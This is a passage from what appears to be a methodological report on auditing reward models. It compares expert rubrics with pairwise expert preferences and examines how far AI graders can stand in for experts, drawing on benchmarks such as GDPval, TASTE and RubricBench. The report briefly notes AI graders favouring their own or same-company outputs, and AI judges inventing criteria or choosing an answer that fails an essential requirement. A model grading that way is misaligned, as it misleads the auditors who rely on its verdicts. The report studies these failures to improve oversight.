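Part of this rise may come from a weak starting point, since someone without financial expertise wrote the rough scale. The sample is also small. If all 30 spreadsheets entered the calculation, the true correlation when the grader uses the rubric could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.80. Even a correlation of 0.62 means the grader's scores account for only 38% (0.62²) of the variation in the experts' scores.

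Correlation also can't be used to detect a constant error, because adding 20 points to every score leaves it unchanged. Krumdick and colleagues found that the grader consistently scored AI-made spreadsheets higher than the experts did, even with the rubric. Experts gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Opus 4.6 61.8% on the ten tasks, while the grader gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on the full set of 25. Because the task sets differ, these gaps only roughly indicate the size of the error. A constant error doesn't change the ranking if every answer in an audit comes from an AI model, but it could put the wrong answer first if some come from people. Experts gave the human professionals an average of 77.2%, which is above the experts' averages for both models but below the grader's.

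A rubric should help a grader less when it compares two answers than when it scores one, because each answer in a pair gives the grader something to measure the other against. *MENLO* (2025), which tests how natural AI answers sound to native speakers of many languages, found that rubrics improved the grading of single answers more than the comparison of pairs. But a grader comparing two answers may still need instructions, because seeing both answers doesn't show it which differences the experts care about.

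### Choosing between answers

*GDPval*, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work, shows why developers want to automate comparisons. Experts compared unlabelled pieces of work in their own occupation, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The published results use nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks per AI model. At an hour each, that is 1,980 hours per model, or about a working year.

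OpenAI therefore trained a grader to make the comparisons. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This five-point gap in agreement suggests a larger gap in accuracy. If the experts' errors are independent, these rates imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%, so the grader would make about 40% more mistakes than an expert. OpenAI recommends expert comparison and does not consider the grader a full substitute.

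Such a grader would also blur an audit. Suppose that one reward model orders 80% of pairs correctly and another 70%. If the grader's verdicts are right 75% of the time and its errors have nothing to do with those of the reward models, the measured accuracies are 65% and 60%:

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

The difference between the reward models shrinks by half, so an auditor needs roughly four times as many pairs to detect it. Using a model grader may still be worthwhile when each expert comparison takes an hour.

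### Judging research proposals

Model graders have had the most trouble where experts themselves find quality hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart while reporting strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing that researcher's preference with the scores of researchers who had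 not taken part in the same discussion.

With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance, and none of the other 18 models was clearly above it. The lowest score, about 41%, could be bad luck on so few pairs, particularly since some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. It could also mean that the model consistently rates proposals higher for something the researchers dislike.

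The 77% depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before the discussions, and with judgments of every level of confidence included, researchers matched held-out colleagues on only 53% of pairs. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Requiring a gap of two points raised it to 83%, but on only about 19 pairs written for the same question. On the unfiltered pairs, a model choosing at random would have matched an expert about as often as another expert did, so matching experts as well as another expert does is a useful standard only where experts agree well above chance.

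In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time to discuss it, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The comparison therefore shows how models fare against quick expert judgments, and both the models and the experts might do better with more time.

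Fable 5 did about as well when it scored proposals separately as when it compared them directly. Its scores put 58% of pairs in the researchers' order, and its comparisons 60%. The written guidance that the researchers had received made more difference, raising Fable 5's accuracy in comparisons from 46% to 60%, though Kimi K3's rose only from 58% to 59%. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models and hurt others. Models given the examples often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

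### Errors that graders share

Auditors sometimes use several graders, but as with the lawyers' pooled choices, this cancels only the errors the graders don't share. If three graders each err on 20% of criteria, their majority verdict errs on about 10% when the errors are independent, but still on 20% when all three err on the same criteria.

*TASTE* reports an error of this kind. Every proposal answered a motivating question, and the guidance told researchers not to focus on how well it did so. The models had the same guidance but still gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. In pairs written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations for their choices were based on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. With only 18 such pairs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a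 vote among these models would not have corrected the error.

In *LEXRUBRIC*, three other graders ranked 18 models almost exactly as Qwen3.6-27B did, each reversing only one or two of the 153 pairs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubric captures stable differences between models rather than one grader's preferences. But a preference shared by all four graders would also produce this agreement.

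The experts matched the main grader's ranking less closely than the other graders did, agreeing on the order of 90% of pairs of models. This doesn't prove that the graders share an error, because the experts ranked only six models, two of which were practically tied. The other graders ranked 18, including several very weak ones that any grader could put at the bottom. A fair test would compare how the experts and the other graders rank the same six models.

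Errors that the grader shares with the reward model are especially harmful in an audit because they make a bad reward model look better. Developers often train reward models on AI judgments, which may come from the grader itself or a closely related model. If both favor answers with many headings, for instance, the grader will mark the reward model's mistakes as correct. Grader errors that are independent of the reward model instead make a good one look worse, as in the calculation for *GDPval*. None of these validation studies measured how often a grader and a reward model make the same mistakes.

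### Favour for a grader's own work

Graders may also favour answers they wrote themselves. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick and colleagues found signs of a strong bias when Sonnet 4.6 graded its own spreadsheets, and they left the model out of part of their analysis.

It is less clear how far this favour extends to other models from the same company. The *LEXRUBRIC* results are somewhat reassuring, because graders from four model families produced nearly the same ranking of models from all four. Criteria with one narrow requirement each may leave little room for favouritism. Pairwise comparisons leave more, and hiding the models' names may not help. The experts in *GDPval* could sometimes guess which company's model had written something from habits such as frequent dashes, and a model grader could pick up the same cues.

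An auditor can test whether a grader favours models from its own company by checking the direction of its errors as well as their number. *PRBench*, for example, chose o4-mini as its grader because it was cheap and agreed well with experts. The validation used answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from GPT-5, which is made by the same company as o4-mini. It reported a single kappa for both models, which would not have revealed whether o4-mini wrongly credited GPT-5 more often than Claude, whereas reporting agreement separately for each model would have.

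### A grader that never finds the fault

A grader can agree with experts on most answers and still miss every case of a rare fault. Suppose 1,000 answers to headache patients include 50 with a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and a physician finds all 50. Grader A flags none of the answers. Grader B flags 25 of the dangerous ones and raises 25 false alarms. Both agree with the physician on 95% of the answers.

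| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses found | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 25 |
| Agreement with the physician | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Both graders agree with the physician on 95% of answers, but kappa and macro F1 reveal that Grader A contributes nothing.

These measures no longer distinguish the two graders when researchers pool this criterion with others, as studies usually do. Suppose the rubric has ten more criteria, physicians mark half of them "met", and each grader matches the physicians on 80% of the ten, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. Over all 11 criteria, each grader agrees with the physicians 81% of the time and has a kappa of 0.62. Both would meet the standard set by the experts in *PRBench*, although one of them would never flag a dangerous dose.

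Pairwise validation has the same weakness. If a dangerous dose decides the physicians' choice in 5% of pairs, and a grader that can't detect it picks at random in those pairs, its overall agreement falls by only 2.5 points. Most validation studies are too small to detect such a drop. The loss could reach five points if the dangerous answers are also longer and the grader favors length.

Auditors should therefore report, for each serious fault, the share of faulty answers that the grader catches. Random samples contain few faulty answers. If 5% of answers contained a dangerous dose, an auditor would need about 1,200 answers to find 60 such cases. Inserting the fault into good answers takes less work, as Farrow and colleagues did with their altered medical answers, though inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the grader catches all 60, its true miss rate is probably below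 5%, because a grader that missed 5% would catch all 60 less than one time in twenty.

### The alternative annotator test

In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a stricter standard, the *alternative annotator test*, for deciding whether a model may replace human raters. It requires at least three experts. The researcher sets one expert, $j$, aside and checks on each item whether the grader or expert $j$ better matches the remaining experts. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the grader matches them at least as well as expert $j$ does, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which expert $j$ matches them at least as well as the grader does. Ties count towards both shares. The grader beats expert $j$ if a statistical test supports

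$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ allows for the grader's lower cost, with a suggested value of 0.2 when the human raters are experts. The researcher repeats this for every expert, and the grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test requires statistical evidence for each win, so a lucky result on a few items isn't enough to pass. The grader must also beat experts individually, not just an average that one careless expert has lowered. *PRBench* had only two experts on each answer, too few for the test. *LEXRUBRIC* had three, so its existing marks could be used.

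However, the allowance is large enough for Grader A to pass. Suppose three physicians all find the 50 dangerous doses that Grader A misses, and everyone agrees on the other 950 answers, which count as ties. When one physician is set aside, the grader matches the other two at least as well as that physician does on 95% of answers, and the physician matches them at least as well as the grader does on 100%. Since 0.95 is more than 1.00 − 0.20, Grader A passes against all three physicians. It would fail on the 50 dangerous answers alone, where the shares are 0% and 100%. An auditor should therefore run the test separately for each serious fault, and set a smaller allowance where a miss could injure someone.

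### A reliable grader can apply a bad rubric

All of these checks test whether the grader applies a rubric as experts would, not whether the rubric is correct. If a criterion contains a wrong figure, as one did in the expert rubric about Shake Shack, a grader and experts who all apply it as written will agree perfectly and penalise a correct answer.

Researchers need to check the criteria separately. In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Rubrics have nearly 18 criteria on average, so if the disputed ones were spread at random, about two-thirds of rubrics would contain at least one. Experts may dispute a criterion because it is wrong or because they would have preferred another, and the grader's agreement with experts is the same either way.

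Chen and colleagues also checked whether their rubrics separated better answers from worse ones. They used the rubrics to score answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes, and flagged any rubric that failed to separate the answers or ranked a smaller model above a larger one. An AI system proposed repairs, legal experts reviewed them, and the researchers dropped questions whose rubrics still separated the answers poorly. This goes further than checking the grader, but it relies on the assumption that the larger model gives the better legal answer. When the smaller model is right, the procedure could flag a sound rubric as faulty.

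Accurate grading also can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. A grader that agreed with the physicians on every criterion of the headache rubric would still give full marks to answer B, which states a wrong dose.

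## How can one audit use both formats?

An auditor can have some experts compare answers, have other experts write rubrics for the same requests, and then study the pairs on which the two formats give different results. Researchers have also combined the formats more closely by turning comparisons into new criteria, asking experts to explain their choices, and giving AI judges a rubric to use when comparing answers. Most of this work aims to improve training or AI judges, so an auditor could borrow its methods but would have little evidence of how they perform in an audit.

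### Turning comparisons into criteria

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria to a rubric while a policy is in training. They give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility scores as well as one that doesn't. For each request, OnlineRubrics works as follows:

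1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. An AI model, o3-mini, reads each pair of answers alongside the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with weights.
3. An AI model removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
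4. A grader scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the training procedure updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 percentage points over training on fixed human-written rubrics. The table shows their results using the previous step's policy as the control.

| Test | Human-written rubrics | Plus criteria drawn from single answers | Plus criteria drawn from pairs |
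|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 48.1% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2% | 33.6% | 38.1% |
| New requests with expert rubrics, score | 39.2% | 40.9% | 41.5% |

The largest gain, on AlpacaEval, shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after the adjustment for length, so longer answers may account for much of it. Pairs still beat single answers on every test in the table, probably because a second answer draws attention to what the first one lacks.

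During extraction, o3-mini selects which differences earn points without expert input or a label showing which answer is better. An auditor could improve on this by using only pairs that experts have compared and giving the model the experts' preferences.

*CLINB* (2025), a benchmark of questions about climate change, combines pairwise preferences with rubrics. Climate experts and advocates compared answers and marked at least one quality on which the preferred answer was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted a rubric for each question from the answers and preferences. Raters disagreed, mostly because they prioritized different criteria. A model that drafts a rubric from conflicting preferences has to choose between the raters' priorities, and experts should check that choice.

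A difference between two answers can also look important by accident. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests each proposed criterion by editing answers. One criterion required an answer to justify its choice in two separate steps. Editing a good answer to break this rule removed the whole justification, so the AI judge preferred the original. But another answer gave a correct justification in one step, and splitting it in two made it no better, which showed that the criterion was unnecessary. In an audit, experts could judge the edited pairs.

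### Asking experts why they chose

Experts can also supply the criteria by choosing an answer and explaining why. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used this method for three kinds of programming help: code completion, chat and edits to existing code. Three engineers reviewed 30 pairs of answers of each kind and said which answer they preferred and why. An AI model condensed their explanations into general criteria and merged these with criteria that GPT-4o had proposed from the pairs.

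The researchers then tested the criteria on about 500 choices of each kind that developers had made while using AI tools. For each criterion $i$, another model recorded $d_i$ as 1 if answer A met it better, −1 if B did, and 0 if neither did. They fitted the formula

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i d_i\Big)$$

once to the developers' choices and once to the choices of each of 13 automated judges, including two reward models. If a judge's $\beta_i$ is higher than the developers', the judge gives that criterion too much weight.

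On eight criteria, the judges as a group differed significantly from the developers. In chat, for example, the judges favoured longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. The two reward models matched the developers' choices on only 46% to 61% of pairs, depending on the model and the kind of help. On 30 pairs for each kind of help, the majority choice of other human annotators matched the developer's 67% to 83% of the time.

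This design tests the engineers' explanations against developers' choices. If a reason sounds convincing but is unrelated to those choices, its $\beta_i$ should be close to zero. But the estimates are uncertain with only 500 pairs, and a criterion can predict choices without causing them.

Such a check matters because people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One annotator chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

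These annotators were not experts, and they could no longer see both answers when they wrote their reasons. A physician who had rejected an answer for a dangerous dose would probably notice a swap. Some justifications also drew on the original choice even though the annotator reported nothing odd. The experiment therefore shows that a plausible reason is weak evidence of what drove a choice, but not that people's reasons for their real choices are false.

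For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who had asked their own questions. Reasons were optional, and clinicians gave them for only 153 choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. In a statistical analysis of all the choices, bold text and lists also predicted which answer clinicians preferred. Some clinicians mentioned clearer formatting, so the stated reasons partly agree with the measured effects. But the choices they explained may not be typical.

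Auditors can get more useful reasons from experts by asking narrower questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how interviewers ask senior practitioners what cues they noticed in particular AI outputs, how the outputs compare and what would have changed their judgment. An auditor can test the last answer by making that change and asking other experts to choose between the outputs.

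### Giving AI judges a rubric for comparisons

A rubric can also help an AI judge predict human preferences on pairs that experts don't have time to read. When Gunjal and colleagues tested this on medical answers, the judge was more accurate with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer than with rubrics the model wrote without one, and both kinds were better than no rubric.

The same advantage appeared in training. Policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench when o3-mini was given reference answers and about 32% when it wasn't. Policies trained on physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter more than who writes the criteria.

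The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had to tell approved answers from deliberately damaged versions, not predict experts' free choices. The reference was probably the approved answer, in which case the rubric described one of the two answers the judge had to compare.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having people write rubrics from the request alone. The researchers selected 1,147 difficult pairs from public preference collections, including many in which the rejected answer was much longer or better formatted.

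| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |

Three conventional reward models scored between 47% and 50%. These scores are low partly because the pairs were chosen for being misleading, but that doesn't explain why human rubrics helped so much more than the judges' own. One user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3%.

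Even a short human rubric helped. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria. However, the requests were mostly general, and specialist work may need more criteria.

The judges still misapplied some correct rubrics. When two answers met every criterion, one judge added a new criterion to pick a winner. Another noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Geng and colleagues tell their AI judge to decide only by the listed criteria and to ignore length and style unless the criteria mention them. An audit should also let the judge declare a tie.

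Poor rubrics can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested a judge based on Qwen3-8B on 300 hard pairs. Its accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics and 49.3% with bad ones. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the sorting produced some of the gap between the two groups.

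Their method, C2, teaches a model to write helpful rubrics and a judge to ignore misleading ones. It needs only recorded preferences. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each rubric $r$ changes the judge's confidence in the preferred answer:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred} \mid r) - \log p(\text{rejected} \mid r)$$

Let $m_0$ be the same quantity without a rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if $m(r)$ is above both zero and $m_0$, and as misleading if $m(r)$ is below both. The researchers train the rubric writer on the most helpful and most misleading rubric for each pair, and train the judge to tell the two apart. If the judge classifies a new rubric as misleading, it compares the answers without the rubric.

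On RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases a judge's choices, C2 scored 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, C2's accuracy on the 300 hard pairs was 70%, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

C2 could extend expert preferences to new pairs, but its rubrics can't independently check those preferences, because C2 selects them for reproducing the recorded choices. If the experts had favoured long answers, C2 would count a rubric that rewarded length as helpful.

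### An audit of 100 pairs

An auditor who keeps the results from the two formats separate can learn from the cases where they disagree. Suppose an auditor has 100 pairs of answers to medical requests. Three physicians compare each pair, and the majority choice counts as the experts' preference. Other physicians write the rubrics and use them to score the answers. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity no pair ties.

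| | Rubric favours the reward model's choice | Rubric favours the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model matches the physicians** | 58 pairs: probably a sound ranking | 14 pairs: probably a coverage gap |
| **Reward model contradicts the physicians** | 12 pairs: possibly a preference swayed by style | 16 pairs: probably a reward model error, with a cause the rubric can help name |

The reward model's accuracy is 72% by preference and 70% by rubric, but the two formats favor different responses in 26 pairs. Some of these disagreements are due to mistakes. If each physician is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of three will be wrong on about 9 pairs in 100.

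In the 14 pairs where only the rubric disagrees, the physicians and the reward model may both have responded to something the rubric doesn't score. Both may also have favored neat formatting, especially if the reward model was trained on similar people's choices.

The physicians may have picked the answer that was quicker to read in the 12 pairs where they disagree with both the rubric and the reward model. But the original headache pair would also be in this group if the reward model, like the rubric, scored answer B higher despite its wrong dose. Dismissing these pairs as matters of style could therefore hide a dangerous fault that both miss.

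In the 16 pairs where the rubric and the physicians both disagree with the reward model, the auditor can look for criteria to which the model gives too little weight. The auditor should compare these pairs with the 58 that the model ranked correctly. Suppose only one answer gives emergency advice in 15 of these 74 pairs, and the model ranks only 6 of the 15 correctly (40%). It ranks 52 of the other 59 correctly (88%). The auditor can then add the missing advice to an answer and see whether the reward rises, which takes hardly any expert time.

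The auditor should also record the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, because a reward model can get worse with little change in its accuracy. When Wu reversed 10% of a reward model's training labels at random, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap.

### The second look

The auditor sends all 26 pairs on which the formats disagree back to experts. The auditor also sends random samples of the pairs on which they agree, say 10 of the 58 and 4 of the 16, because the formats can agree for a bad reason. Two physicians who have not seen the pair compare the answers without the rubric and without knowing why the auditor chose it. They write down which passage decided their choice and what change would reverse it. After that, they see the rubric marks and explain any disagreement.

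| Finding (constructed) | Only the rubric disagreed (14) | Only the physicians disagreed (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion or wrong weight | 8 | 4 |
| Rater marked a criterion wrongly | 2 | 1 |
| First choice followed style | 2 | 5 |
| Too close to call | 2 | 2 |

If the auditor reverses the seven choices that followed style and drops the four close calls, the reward model is right on 73 of 96 pairs, or 76%. That figure may be too high, because the auditor has corrected only the pairs on which the formats disagreed. If the physicians also overturned one of the ten pairs sampled from the 58, about six of the 58 would be wrong, and accuracy would drop to 67 of 96, or 70%. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, so the auditor should report the original 72% as the main result and use the second look to explain it.

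### Keeping the formats independent

The disagreements are informative only if neither format has influenced the other. The auditor can protect their independence by doing the work in this order:

1. Divide the requests into a development set and a test set.
2. Have experts compare answers in the development set and explain their choices. Use their reasons, along with differences that an AI model suggests, to draft general criteria.
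3. Have other experts write a rubric for each test request, using the request and the general criteria but not the test answers. Allow no changes after this point.
4. Collect preferences on the test pairs from experts who have not seen the rubrics.
5. Have a separate group mark the test answers against the rubrics, without seeing the preferences or the rewards.
6. Compare the verdicts and begin the second look.

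A physician who has just read a rubric will tend to look for the items on it, so their preference may merely repeat the rubric. A rubric writer who has seen the test answers can write criteria that suit the one they prefer. But writing rubrics without seeing those answers makes unexpected faults easier to miss, so the writers need to learn from the development set.

Criteria drawn from one set of pairs will nearly always fit that set, so the auditor needs a separate test set to check whether they predict new choices. This check works for general criteria such as "gives a safe dose", but not for a criterion about limewater, which is useless for other requests. If the test pairs suggest new criteria, those need to be tested on fresh pairs too. The auditor should also withhold the test rubrics from the developer.

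With a small panel, the same physician can write rubrics for some requests and compare answers to others, but nobody should do both for the same request.

### What it costs

The estimate below uses JudgmentBench's median times for comparing and marking, and the 18 minutes clinicians spent on each accepted rubric in the Hyperscribe study. The times for explained choices and the second look are assumptions.

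| Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| 50 development pairs, two experts each, 5 minutes per explained choice | 8 |
| 100 rubrics, 18 minutes each | 30 |
| 100 test pairs, three experts each, 1.92 minutes per comparison | 10 |
| 200 test answers, marked once, 4.73 minutes each | 16 |
| 40 pairs in the second look, two experts each, 10 minutes per expert | 13 |
| **Total** | **77** |

At $100 an hour, the audit would cost about $7,700, but harder work could cost far more. Each ClinConsensus case and its rubric took 8 hours or more to write, and at that rate 100 rubrics would take at least 800 hours.

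The test preferences take 10 hours and are enough to measure the reward model's accuracy. The other 67 hours go toward finding out why the model fails and whether the experts' choices can be trusted.

Using 25 requests with four answers each, and four pairs per request, would save about 30 hours of writing and marking, but one bad rubric would then affect four pairs. An auditor could instead have experts write rubrics only for the 28 pairs that the reward model got wrong and a dozen of the others chosen at random, without telling the experts which are which. That would save about 27 hours and still help explain the reward model's errors, but it would find fewer coverage gaps in pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.
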